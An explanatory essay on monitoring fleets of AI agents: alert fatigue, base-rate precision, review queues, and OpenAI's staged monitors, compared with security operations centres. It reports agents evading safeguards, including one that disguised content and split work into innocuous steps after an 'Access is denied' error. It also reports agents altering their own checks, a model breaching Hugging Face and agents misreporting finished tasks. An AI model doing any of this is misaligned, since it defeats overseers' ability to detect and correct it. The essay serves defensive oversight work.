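# Alert fatigue and incident correlation when monitoring large fleets of AI agents

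## How a fleet of AI agents is monitored

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a company database, with little human guidance between steps. A fleet is all the agents that one organisation runs, often copies of the same model working in parallel. Monitoring a fleet means recording what every agent does, using software to flag suspicious records, and deciding how to respond to each one.

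People cannot monitor a large fleet of agents by watching it live. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in the company's research organisation did 3.1 eight-hour workdays of work for every workday of human labour in mid-August 2026. Watching all of it would mean following almost 25 hours of agent activity for each day a colleague worked. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the humans'. Some researchers now run four or more agents at once, counting the subagents that those agents start.

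Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for taking action (editing files, running code, making payments) rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use. A mistake with one of these tools changes something outside the conversation, and someone may have to undo it.

### From trace to response

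IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a coding agent used in OpenAI's own engineering work that ran into an "Access is denied" error. The agent tried several ways around the restriction, disguised content that might have looked suspicious, and split one piece of work into small steps, none of which looked alarming alone. It eventually switched to a method that complied with the rules.

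A trace is the record of an agent's run. It includes the agent's instructions, its actions, the results its tools returned, and any visible reasoning. Visible reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the text a model writes for itself as it works through a problem.

A monitor is an automated system, often itself an AI model, that reads traces or system logs and flags suspicious ones. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) explains that some monitors read only the agent's actions, some only its reasoning, and some both. How much of the trace a monitor reads at once also affects what it flags. In the "Access is denied" case, a monitor that judged each step separately might have passed every step.

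Each flag a monitor raises is an alert, and an alert can mislead in two ways. Suppose a monitor detects agents that send company files to outside servers. If it flags an agent that only moved a file between two internal folders, the alert is a false positive, because the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect did not occur. If the agent did send the file out, but a manager had asked for that, the alert is a benign trigger, meaning that it was accurate but the behaviour was legitimate. Better detection prevents false positives but not benign triggers, because in those cases the monitor has already detected the behaviour correctly and is missing only the information that someone gave permission. Teams often deal with a recurring benign trigger by writing a suppression rule, an exception that stops the monitor from raising that kind of alert again.

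A monitor's precision is the share of its alerts that are genuine. The base rate is the share of all runs or events that are bad, whether or not anything flagged them. A low base rate lowers precision even when the monitor is good.

The next step is triage, a quick first decision on whether to dismiss an alert, queue it or escalate it. If an alert is escalated, a person or another AI system investigates it by reading the trace closely and checking it against other records to try to establish what happened and why. For the most serious alerts, the monitoring system sends a page, an urgent notification that calls a responder at any hour. The response might be to stop the agent, cancel its passwords, restore what it deleted, or change the conditions that caused the problem. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that detection can trigger automated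 safeguards as well as human review.

In the "Access is denied" case, the wording of the developer prompt had encouraged the behaviour. This prompt gives an agent its standing instructions before any user's request. OpenAI rewrote the prompt, and similar cases became rarer but did not disappear.

That outcome shows why an alert differs from an incident. An incident is an underlying event that needs a response, and it may produce one alert, many or none. Here the incident is arguably the faulty wording. Any agent with the same prompt could have behaved the same way and triggered its own alert. Someone who closed those alerts one at a time, each with a sensible note about an overeager agent, would have left the faulty wording in place.

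### The security operations centre

Companies used a similar process long before they had AI agents. A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems and investigates alerts. Laptops, servers, email systems and network equipment send it their logs, and detection software searches the logs for signs of an intrusion, such as a login from an unexpected country or a program that starts encrypting files. Junior analysts typically do the triage, often in shifts around the clock. They pass alerts they cannot explain to senior colleagues, who investigate and try to remove any attacker they find.

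Monitoring a fleet of AI agents closely resembles the work of a security operations center (SOC). In both, a small group of people must find the few events that matter in an enormous stream of mostly innocent activity, using automated detectors that are often wrong. SOCs have had decades to discover how this arrangement fails, whereas the monitoring of agent fleets is too new to have much of a record. Srikumar and Nguyen, who compare the two at length, describe analysts overwhelmed by thousands of alerts a day, many of them false positives, and cite a figure of 71% of SOC professionals experiencing burnout.

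They also take two remedies from the same field. Network engineers stopped trying to store everything and recorded a sample, such as one packet of data in every thousand. The engineers also watched some systems more closely than others, depending on what an intruder could do there. Similarly, an agent that summarises meeting notes needs less scrutiny than one that checks loan applications.

Sampling carries over from network monitoring to AI agents less well than tiering does. One packet in a thousand gives a fair picture of a network's traffic, but an agent incident can consist of a single unauthorised action in a single trace, which a sample would most likely miss. OpenAI has instead tried to cover nearly everything.

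Srikumar and Nguyen point out that the reviewer's task also differs. In their example, a bank uses agents to take on new clients. When a monitor flags a possible compliance violation, the reviewer has to decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory. This requires knowledge of banking, so skill at triage is not enough.

### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

The most detailed public figures on a working fleet monitor come from OpenAI, which in March 2026 described the one that watches its internal coding agents. The monitor was built around OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking model. IT Brief UK reports that it received the full history of each session, including the messages, the reasoning, and what the tools did and returned. It reviewed each session within 30 minutes of the session ending and assigned a category and a severity. People saw only the sessions it flagged as problematic.

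OpenAI's monitor reviewed tens of millions of traces over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity. Many of these were red-teaming conversations, in which staff deliberately provoke bad behaviour to test the safeguards, so their alerts were benign triggers. No real conversation reached the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

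The reviewers had a light load. A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, shared between a safety oversight team and a security response team. But the number of alerts depends heavily on the monitor's threshold for flagging a trace. If the fleet had produced 30 million traces, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the monitor had flagged one in every thousand, the same teams would have faced 30,000 alerts, or about 200 a day.

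The absence of top-severity alerts is some evidence that nothing serious happened, but the monitor may have missed something. To judge how likely that is, one needs the false-negative rate, the share of truly bad runs that a monitor fails to flag, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet measure this with confidence on real traffic. Its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, plus others that nobody had reported. This is only a partial check, because employees are unlikely to report misbehaviour that is hard for a person to notice. OpenAI's latest monitor also scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, though the company cautioned that the test was in several respects easier than real work.

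Less than 0.1% of traffic from OpenAI's internal coding agents was not monitored, and most of that came from unusual or local setups. The figure does not cover the agents OpenAI ran elsewhere.

### The staged system of August 2026

Models in development also use tools, both during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and in capability evaluations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that monitoring had focused on internal deployments and the most advanced training runs, and had not covered every run with tools. One model outside that coverage broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

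OpenAI then made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its Sol model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also announced monitoring of every use as an agent of Astra, a stronger model that was still in development. It did so after tests in which it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

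The new system works in stages to reduce cost. A monitor that is itself a large language model has to process everything it checks. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a research digest, notes that a monitor about as capable as the model it watches can double the cost of running that model. Activation classifiers, also called probes, are far cheaper. As a model produces each token (a word or piece of a word), its network computes a large set of internal numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that has learned which patterns in the activations tend to accompany trouble. Since the model computes the activations anyway, reading them adds very little cost.

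OpenAI runs probes on every token. When a probe detects a possible concern, the system passes the case to automated investigators, which use progressively more computing power. They examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system surfaces the activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive.

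OpenAI puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute that the system monitors, inference being the running of a model as opposed to its training. The cost varies a good deal between workloads. A simple formula shows what drives it:

overhead ≈ p + f × c

Here p is the cost of the probes, f is the share of activity they pass on to investigators, and c is the cost of investigating activity relative to the cost of producing it. If p is close to zero and investigating costs as much as producing (c = 1), an overhead of 20% means that investigators examine about a fifth of all activity. If investigating costs four times as much, they examine about a twentieth. OpenAI's August account gives only the total overhead, so the actual split is unknown.

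The same formula explains how the overhead can fall much lower. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, cut the overhead of its constitutional classifiers, which screen a model's outputs for policy violations, from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a more intensive one on the small share that the first check flagged. It is doubtful that agent monitoring can reach so low an overhead, since an investigator may have to follow hours of work to judge a single action. Checking in stages also has a drawback, because the later stages never examine anything the first one misses.

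By October the design had grown further. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists, in order, activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. The company tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic. Models now do much of the triage that a security operations center would give to junior analysts.

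### How a fleet differs from an office network

A security operations center monitors people and machines that are mostly unlike one another. If one clerk misuses a password, that is little evidence that another clerk will. Agents in a fleet, however, may share the same weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) and often the same instructions, tasks and tools. They then also share weaknesses, and a situation that triggers a weakness in one agent can trigger it in hundreds on the same afternoon, so the number of alerts is a poor guide to the number of problems.

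Agents also act faster than human intruders. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an agent at Meta that exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. Two hours would be fast detection in many investigations of human intruders, but an agent and its copies can issue commands for that whole time without a break. OpenAI's March monitor read sessions only after they ended, so it could help repair damage and prevent a repeat but could not interrupt a session. The August system can raise an alert during a run, although an agent can do a lot in half an hour.

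Coding agents may also have detailed information about their safeguards. IT Brief UK notes that OpenAI's internal agents can read the documentation and code behind some safeguards and, in some cases, try to alter them.

According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one frontier AI agent now typically monitors another. The two may come from the same developer and have similar training, so the monitor might overlook the agent's mistakes.

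A monitor has often been able to read an agent's reasoning and find a plan before the agent acts on it, an advantage that security analysts don't have when they monitor employees. However, UK AISI reported in December 2026 that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable signal.

### Overload, missed connections and distraction

Even when detectors work well, reviewers can misjudge the alerts they raise. The most obvious cause is overload. When alerts arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, some wait for days and others get only a glance. Over time, reviewers develop alert fatigue, a decline in attention and judgement caused by handling too many alerts, most of them false or unimportant. They then find it hard to tell a genuine alert from the many similar ones that came to nothing.

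Reviewers who keep up with the alert queue can still miss an incident that affects many agents. Ten reviewers may each receive one odd alert from a different agent, find a tolerable explanation and close it, even though a single fault, influence or plan caused all ten. The defence against this is alert correlation, which groups alerts that come from the same incident. Correlation is harder in a fleet of agents than among people in an office, because copies of one model behave alike anyway, so similar behaviour in two of them may not indicate a shared cause of this kind.

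Unlike those two failures, which can happen without anyone intending them, distraction is deliberate. An outside attacker, a dishonest insider or conceivably an agent can try to use up reviewers' limited hours, so that the one alert that matters arrives while everyone is busy with something else.

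## Why most alerts are false and why backlogs form

Almost every run in a fleet is harmless, so a monitor that wrongly flags even a small share of harmless runs raises far more false alerts than there are bad runs. These false alerts make up most of the alerts reviewers receive each day, and a backlog forms if alerts arrive faster than reviewers can check them.

### Precision and the base rate

Three quantities determine a monitor's precision: the base rate b, the detection rate d (the share of bad runs that the monitor flags, which many papers call recall), and the false-positive rate h (the share of harmless runs that the monitor flags).

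Out of N runs, N × b are bad, and the monitor flags N × b × d of them. The remaining N × (1 − b) runs are harmless, and it flags N × (1 − b) × h of those. Dividing the genuine alerts by all alerts gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × h)

This is Bayes' rule. It converts the probability that a bad run raises an alert, which developers can measure in tests, into the probability that an alert points to a bad run, which reviewers want to know. When bad runs are rare, precision reaches one half only if h is no larger than about b × d. If one run in 50,000 is bad, even a monitor that catches every bad run must flag no more than about one in 50,000 harmless runs to reach that precision.

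Benign triggers count as false alerts in this calculation and belong in h too, because the run was harmless and someone still has to look at the alert.

People who estimate such probabilities by intuition tend to ignore b, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives a medical example. A test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because in a population of a million the test flags 99 of the 100 sick people and 9,999 healthy ones.

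### Axelsson's intrusion detector

Axelsson then applied the formula to computer security. The example is a small site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers and a couple of dozen users. Its machines write about 1,000,000 log records a day. Axelsson assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion and b is 2 in 100,000. A single security officer, who probably has other duties, answers the alarms.

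In Axelsson's example, a detector that catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000 has a precision of 66%, meaning that 66% of the records it flags are real intrusions. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, precision falls only to 58%. But if it wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000, precision falls to about 2% even with perfect detection. Axelsson also grouped the records into events of ten, which gives 100,000 events a day. If the detector wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000, the security officer gets about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Axelsson expected that the officer would have stopped caring by that point.

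Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by false positives than by failures to recognise attacks. In published tests of the time, some detectors came close to the required false-positive rate of one in 100,000, but several others had rates ten to a thousand times too high.

The base rate in this example is an assumption, and so is the claim that officers lose faith in alarms once half of them are false. Axelsson took that claim from studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants because nobody had run the experiment in computer security. Neither assumption affects the formula. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) still calls the low base rate a primary driver of alert fatigue, and cites a large SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

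*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) uses the argument to estimate how many analysts a large network would need. Based on a 2011 figure, the network receives 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of them produces about 443,000 false alerts an hour. If an analyst can handle 12 alerts an hour, the network needs almost 37,000 analysts on every shift. The estimate is so high partly because it treats each packet as a separate case, and Erbacher notes that the problem is milder for detectors that judge whole sessions.

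### Runs, steps and calls

Agent monitors face the same choice of unit, because they can judge a whole run, a single step or a single tool call. Smaller units create more chances for error in each run. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a probe for calls in which an agent leaks information, with its threshold set to flag 5% of benign calls. At that threshold, 59% of episodes contained at least one flag. The 5% figure matters if each flag sends one call to a reviewer, and the 59% figure matters if each flag stops the agent.

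Scoring by the run has a different drawback. It can make a monitor look better than it is. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested a guardrail that searches agents' code for 847 suspicious patterns. The guardrail flagged 86% of the runs in which an agent went rogue, but more than three-quarters of its alerts fired on harmless steps before the agent had done anything wrong. A run-by-run score counts those alerts as detections, but a reviewer who opened the flagged step would find ordinary code and might well close the alert.

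### A worked example for a fleet

In an illustrative example, a fleet completes 100,000 runs a day, of which 2 are bad. The monitor flags 90% of bad runs and 0.5% of harmless ones.

- Genuine alerts: 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 a day
- False alerts: 99,998 × 0.005 ≈ 500 a day
- Precision: 1.8 / 501.8 ≈ 0.4%

At 20 minutes per alert, a day's alerts take about 167 hours to review. That requires 21 people working eight-hour shifts without breaks, and on an average day they find fewer than two bad runs. At Erbacher's faster rate of 12 alerts an hour, the review still takes 42 hours.

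The invented base rate is plausible. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents raised between 1 and 10 moderate-severity alerts per 100,000 traces, including staff tests. Any bad runs the monitor missed would raise the true rate.

Benchmarks for agent monitors usually have a far higher share of bad runs than this. In the main test set of StepShield, 8.1% of runs are rogue, which Felicia and colleagues consider conservative because other benchmarks report failure rates of 24% and higher. Most of those benchmarks are designed to make agents fail, so they are a poor guide to a company's ordinary traffic. A monitor that catches 95.4% of rogue runs and flags 5.6% of harmless ones has a precision of about 60% on the StepShield test set. In the illustrative fleet, the same monitor would have a precision of about 0.03% and raise 5,600 false alerts a day.

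The term "false alarm rate" is also ambiguous. Erbacher found papers that use it for several different formulas. The illustrative monitor has a false alarm rate of 0.5% if the term means the share of harmless runs it flags, 99.6% if it means the share of alerts that are false, and 10% if it means the share of bad runs it misses, as it does in some papers. Accuracy, the share of all runs that a monitor classifies correctly, is misleading too. The illustrative monitor is 99.5% accurate, but a monitor that never flagged anything would be 99.998% accurate.

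Fleet monitoring may not have to overwhelm reviewers with alerts. The false-positive rate of OpenAI's monitor for moderate alerts was at most about one-fiftieth of the illustrative monitor's, though its false-negative rate is unknown.

### Adding a second stage

One remedy is to have a second monitor check alerts before people see them. If it keeps 95% of the genuine alerts, how much it helps depends almost entirely on how many false alerts it removes.

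| What people review | Genuine alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every alert from the first monitor | 1.8 | 500 | 0.4% | 167 hours |
| Alerts left by a second stage that keeps 2% of false ones | 1.71 | 10 | 15% | 4 hours |
| Alerts left by a second stage that keeps 20% of false ones | 1.71 | 100 | 2% | 34 hours |

The odds form of Bayes' rule makes the difference easier to follow. Before any monitoring, the odds that a run is bad are about 1 to 50,000. An alert from the first monitor multiplies those odds by d/h, which is 0.9/0.005 = 180, raising them to about 1 to 278. If the second stage keeps 2% of false alerts, it multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.02 = 47.5, raising them to about 1 to 6. If it keeps 20%, it multiplies them by only 4.75, raising them to about 1 to 59.

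A test on ordinary traffic might not distinguish the two versions of the second stage, since each could flag 2% of harmless runs. But the second stage only receives runs that the first monitor has flagged, including 500 harmless ones a day. These might be clean-up jobs that delete many files, which the first monitor misclassifies as sabotage. A second stage that processes the same trace in much the same way will often repeat the mistake, and automated reviewers often do share errors. The calculation should therefore use the share of the first monitor's false alerts that the second stage keeps, measured by running the second stage on those alerts.

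Any second stage also loses some genuine alerts. Here the two stages together catch 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% of bad runs. Over a year with 730 bad runs, the first monitor misses 73 and the second stage dismisses another 33 that the first had caught. That loss may be acceptable when the alternative is 167 hours of reading a day, but the 33 would be awkward to explain afterwards because the system had flagged each one.

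### From a flow of alerts to a queue

Precision describes the mix of alerts. Whether they pile up depends on how fast they arrive and how fast reviewers clear them. In the simplest model in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, there is one reviewer. Alerts arrive at an average rate of λ per hour, and the reviewer, when busy, clears them at an average rate of μ per hour. As long as λ is smaller than μ, the mean time from an alert's arrival to the end of its review is

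mean time to clear = 1 / (μ − λ)

At 20 minutes per review, μ is 3 per hour. The load is λ/μ, the share of the time that the reviewer is busy.

| Load | Alerts per hour | Mean time to clear | Average number of alerts waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 40 minutes | 1 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 100 minutes | 4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 9 |
| 95% | 2.85 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 19 |
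| 99% | 2.97 | 33 hours 20 minutes | 99 |

Going from 80% to 95% load adds fewer than four alerts to an eight-hour shift but makes the average delay four times as long. This happens because alerts arrive unevenly, and a reviewer can't use a quiet hour to work on alerts that haven't arrived yet. Near full load, reviewers have little spare time to catch up, so the backlog from a busy period lasts. In this model, one alert in ten takes more than 2.3 times the mean delay, or over 15 hours at 95% load.

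The model makes strong assumptions:

- Alerts arrive at random and independently of one another, at a constant average rate.
- Review times vary randomly around their average in a particular way (an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones).
- The reviewer takes alerts in order of arrival, never goes home, and works at the same speed and quality however long the queue gets.
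- The queue has been running long enough to settle down, which takes a long time near full load.

Some of these assumptions make the model too pessimistic. A real team puts urgent alerts first, and sharing a queue among several reviewers is more efficient than having a single reviewer, because an alert waits only when everyone is busy. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) uses the multi-reviewer version of the model to describe agents that escalate decisions to people. In that version, ten reviewers at 80% load clear an alert in about 24 minutes on average, most of which is the review itself. At 95% load, the average is about 53 minutes. Delays still rise sharply, but at a higher load than with one reviewer. Other assumptions make the model too optimistic, especially that reviewers are always on duty. If alerts arrive around the clock but the team works only eight hours a day, each workday starts with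 sixteen hours of unreviewed alerts.

Besanson draws two lessons from the model. The rule for when an agent must escalate determines the reviewers' workload, so an organisation should choose the rule and the number of reviewers together. The wait for a decision must also be shorter than the time within which someone can still undo the action. In one of Besanson's examples, an agent must wait for a manager's approval before placing a purchase order of €50,000 or more, and the system refuses the order if no decision comes within 600 seconds. A backlog then blocks legitimate work. If the system let orders through on timeout instead, the check would stop working when the managers were busiest.

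Once alerts arrive faster on average than the team can review them, the average wait for review is no longer stable. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for rationing human review of AI output, proves that the backlog then grows without limit. It also shows that if demand grows by a steady percentage while capacity stays fixed, the share of cases admitted for review has to shrink at the same pace to keep the backlog bounded. For example, if a fleet's alerts double every year and the review team stays the same size, the share it can review halves each year.

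### Bursts from a common cause

Independence between alerts is the assumption that fails most badly in a fleet. If someone changes the standing instructions of several hundred agents and the new wording leads them all to try a forbidden command, their alerts arrive within minutes of one another. An outage that sends many agents looking for a workaround at once would have a similar effect, even if every agent behaved well.

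The ten reviewers at 80% load can clear 30 alerts an hour and normally receive 24. If a common cause adds 300 alerts at once, the next alert to arrive has ten hours of work ahead of it. The backlog shrinks by 6 alerts an hour, so it takes 50 hours to clear. At 95% load it would take 200 hours, more than eight days of round-the-clock work. Such an event barely changes the long-run average load, so a team can look comfortably staffed on a monthly chart and still leave an unrelated, urgent alert unread for ten hours.

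There is some direct evidence that agent alerts cluster. In its test of leak probes, *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* found that flags touched 59% of episodes. Independent flags at the same rate would have touched about 69%, so flags tended to fall in the same episodes. The paper does not measure clustering across a fleet, but it would be surprising if copies of one model with the same instructions produced independent alerts.

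A team can plan for a burst of alerts of a given size if it keeps spare capacity. *Flow-by-Flow* shows that if arrivals never exceed capacity by more than some fixed total over any stretch of time, the backlog never exceeds its starting size plus that total. The team can also avoid most of the work by recognising that the 300 alerts belong to one incident, which then needs one investigation and perhaps a few spot checks. However, the team may mistakenly include an unrelated alert that arrives in the same hour.

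Hurried reviewing can prolong a backlog. *Queue & AI* (2026) models people who check AI work, in which the errors they miss create rework that rejoins the queue as new arrivals. AI help can therefore cut the average human time per task and still lengthen the average wait. It relieves an overloaded team only if review time plus expected rework is less than the time people would have needed to do the task themselves. Similarly, if a reviewer dismisses a genuine alert about a faulty instruction, every agent that follows that instruction can keep raising alerts.

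### What a higher threshold costs

The easiest way to shorten the queue is to raise the monitor's threshold. Most monitors produce a score and issue an alert when it passes the threshold, so a higher threshold means fewer false alerts but also fewer genuine ones. How many genuine alerts are lost depends on how well the scores separate bad runs from harmless ones.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines false success, in which an agent reports that it has finished a task when it hasn't. With a detector set to flag the most suspicious 10% of runs, reviewers would find 72% of false successes, and half of the flagged runs would be real cases. These figures imply that about 7% of all runs were false successes. At a 5% flag rate, reviewers would find only 51% of them. Precision would rise to roughly 70%, so reviewers would probably think the monitor had improved, but for every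 1,000 runs, halving the reviews from 100 to 50 would raise the number of missed cases from about 19 to about 34.

Switching to a different monitor model often involves a similar trade-off. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 samples, half of them misbehaviour. Models that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms, but the correlation was only moderate (−0.54). Many models did worse than others on both counts, so choosing a better monitor can still reduce both kinds of error. When the monitors had to quote evidence for their verdicts, they missed fewer violations of safety rules and permissions, but their false alarms rose sharply.

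When cases are hard enough, there may be no useful alert threshold. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, scored 125 agent actions, many of them deliberately ambiguous or disguised, and found that a monitor could catch every dangerous action only by flagging nearly all the safe ones. One person had labelled the actions, and the labels are debatable. When Turan had a language model judge the same actions in the role of three reviewers, the pragmatic one called 87 of them safe and the cautious one only 45. Some of the monitor's apparent errors may therefore be disagreements about what counts as dangerous. Ordinary traffic is also much easier to judge than this set.

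A low threshold can also lead to missed incidents if overloaded reviewers start approving whatever they see. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 50 reviews and then gets steadily worse. When every action was sent to this reviewer, 39% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 22% when only 72% of actions were sent. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, so the simulation shows that the best threshold can be somewhere in the middle but gives little evidence of where it is for real people.

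The effect of a higher threshold also depends on how many runs an incident affects. Suppose it cuts the detection rate per run from 90% to 50%. The chance of missing an incident confined to one run then rises from 10% to 50%. If the monitor's misses were independent, an incident affecting ten runs would still almost certainly raise an alert, because the chance of missing all ten is about one in a thousand. The higher threshold would then mainly miss incidents confined to one run. But copies of one agent may misbehave in nearly identical ways, so a monitor that scores one just below the threshold may score them all there. In the worst case, the monitor is as likely to miss an incident affecting ten runs as one affecting a single run.

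*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load for each reviewer in advance. When alerts exceed it, the organisation has to slow its agents down, pause the low-priority ones or bring in more reviewers. Paused agents stop generating alerts, which gives reviewers time to catch up. A security operations center rarely has this option, because it can't easily stop employees from working when its analysts fall behind.

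## What heavy alert loads do to reviewers

Attention experiments and accidents in other industries give good reason to doubt the queue model's assumption that a reviewer judges the last alert of a shift as well as the first. Reviewers can fail because they get too many alerts, because they have stopped believing them, or because genuine ones are so rare. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others.

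### What fills the queue

Many of the alerts that security analysts complain about as false positives are accurate. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 people from seven security operations centers. Of the 20 survey respondents, 14 agreed that their tools often raise false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts from intrusion detectors overwhelming. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate.

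When the interviewers asked what made an alarm false, several interviewees distinguished benign triggers from errors by faulty detectors. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that benign triggers made up most of the supposed false positives. For example, one manager's detectors kept correctly reporting vulnerable versions of Java at companies that had a lot of vulnerable Java. The same manager described a bad detector that raised an alarm for a database attack whenever a customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, because the phrase is also a database command. The team could not switch the detector off, since it also covered real attacks.

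Many benign triggers arise because nobody told the analysts about a change. One team investigated a surge of unfamiliar network traffic and eventually learned that colleagues had installed a new security tool. The networking team, which sat next to them, hadn't known about the tool either.

The sample is small and came through managers, so the counts are weak evidence. Survey participants who gave numbers also differed widely, with one saying that 1 in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat and another saying 1 in 4. But the interviews help explain why Kokulu and colleagues, who had earlier interviewed 18 SOC members, found them unconcerned about false positives. If analysts use that term only for faulty detectors, they can be unconcerned about false positives and still spend most of the day on alerts that aren't real threats.

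In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted the network alerts at the SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where nine people protect thousands of servers and more than 17,000 users. The network monitor raised 115.6 million alerts on 1,329 days between April 2018 and July 2022. The average was about 135,000 a day until August 2020 and about 25,000 a day from December 2020. In the later period, an automatic system dealt with 45% of the alerts, mostly by blocking the addresses they came from, which left about 13,800 a day. At one minute each, those would occupy 29 people for a full eight-hour shift, so the nine cannot have read them one by one.

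For the period from December 2020, Yang and colleagues worked with the SOC's analysts to sort the alerts by cause.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Attack attempts that failed | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |

Almost all the benign triggers came from a few sources: security testers from outside firms working with the SOC, failures in the SOC's own logging, and partners' websites hosted on the centre's machines. The logging failures made up about 18% of all alerts, though they are hardly security alerts. The most persistent "attacker" in the data, active on 573 days, was a test scanner that a SOC member had set up and never documented.

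Ndichu and colleagues cite the 0.01% in the last row as evidence of the low base rate. That figure comes from three successful attacks, one of which produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts in about three and a half hours. Without that attack, only 13 of 14.4 million alerts, or roughly one in a million, would have pointed to a successful attack. The share of genuine alerts therefore depends heavily on how many alerts each attack triggers.

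Over the four years, the centre suffered 11 successful attacks. The team found seven through the network monitor and learned of the other four from account owners or other outside sources. In one of the seven, someone with an internal account was mining cryptocurrency, which set off a single relevant alert on a day with 24,921 alerts. The SOC had written a rule for this behaviour after an earlier mining case, so the alert probably looked different from the rest. A large number of alerts seems to be less of a problem when the important one is unusual than when it resembles thousands of harmless ones. Alerts from copies of one agent are likely to resemble each other.

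The first alert from the noisy break-in came at 3:44 one morning in November 2021, and an analyst recognised the attack at 7:11. This fits a pattern in the SOC's older records, which cover 227 attacks over 20 years. Where the reports gave times, more attacks began outside working hours than during them, while discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 in the morning and on Mondays. The SOC runs around the clock but has fewer people at night, so thin staffing may explain the delay as much as fatigue does.

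### The present state, and the trouble with vendors' figures

*Alert Fatigue in Security Operations Centres* (Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) surveys the research and groups it by whether software takes over a task, assists the analyst or collaborates with them. Ndichu and colleagues (2026) based their survey on 87 core studies, few of which tested anything in a working security operations centre. They report that analysts who face a steady stream of weak alerts write blanket suppression rules, skim by severity and rely too much on the tool's severity scores. If all the alerts from an incident score low, it can then pass without anyone reading any of them.

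They also propose three measures of alert fatigue: the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision, the share of benign alerts that analysts wrongly judge malicious, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. For the third, which is closest to what people usually mean by fatigue, they cite analysts' perceptions and practitioner reports rather than measurements.

Most SOCs probably could not supply such a measurement. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) surveyed 444 people who work in security operations. The number of incidents handled is the measure SOCs report most often, at 70%, and has been for ten years. It shows how busy a team is but not what the team missed.

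The teams are also small. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) reports that 79% of SOCs operate around the clock and that the most common team size is two to ten people. A week has 168 hours, so filling one seat continuously takes at least four people working 40-hour weeks. Even a team of ten has only about two people on duty on average, before accounting for holidays and sickness.

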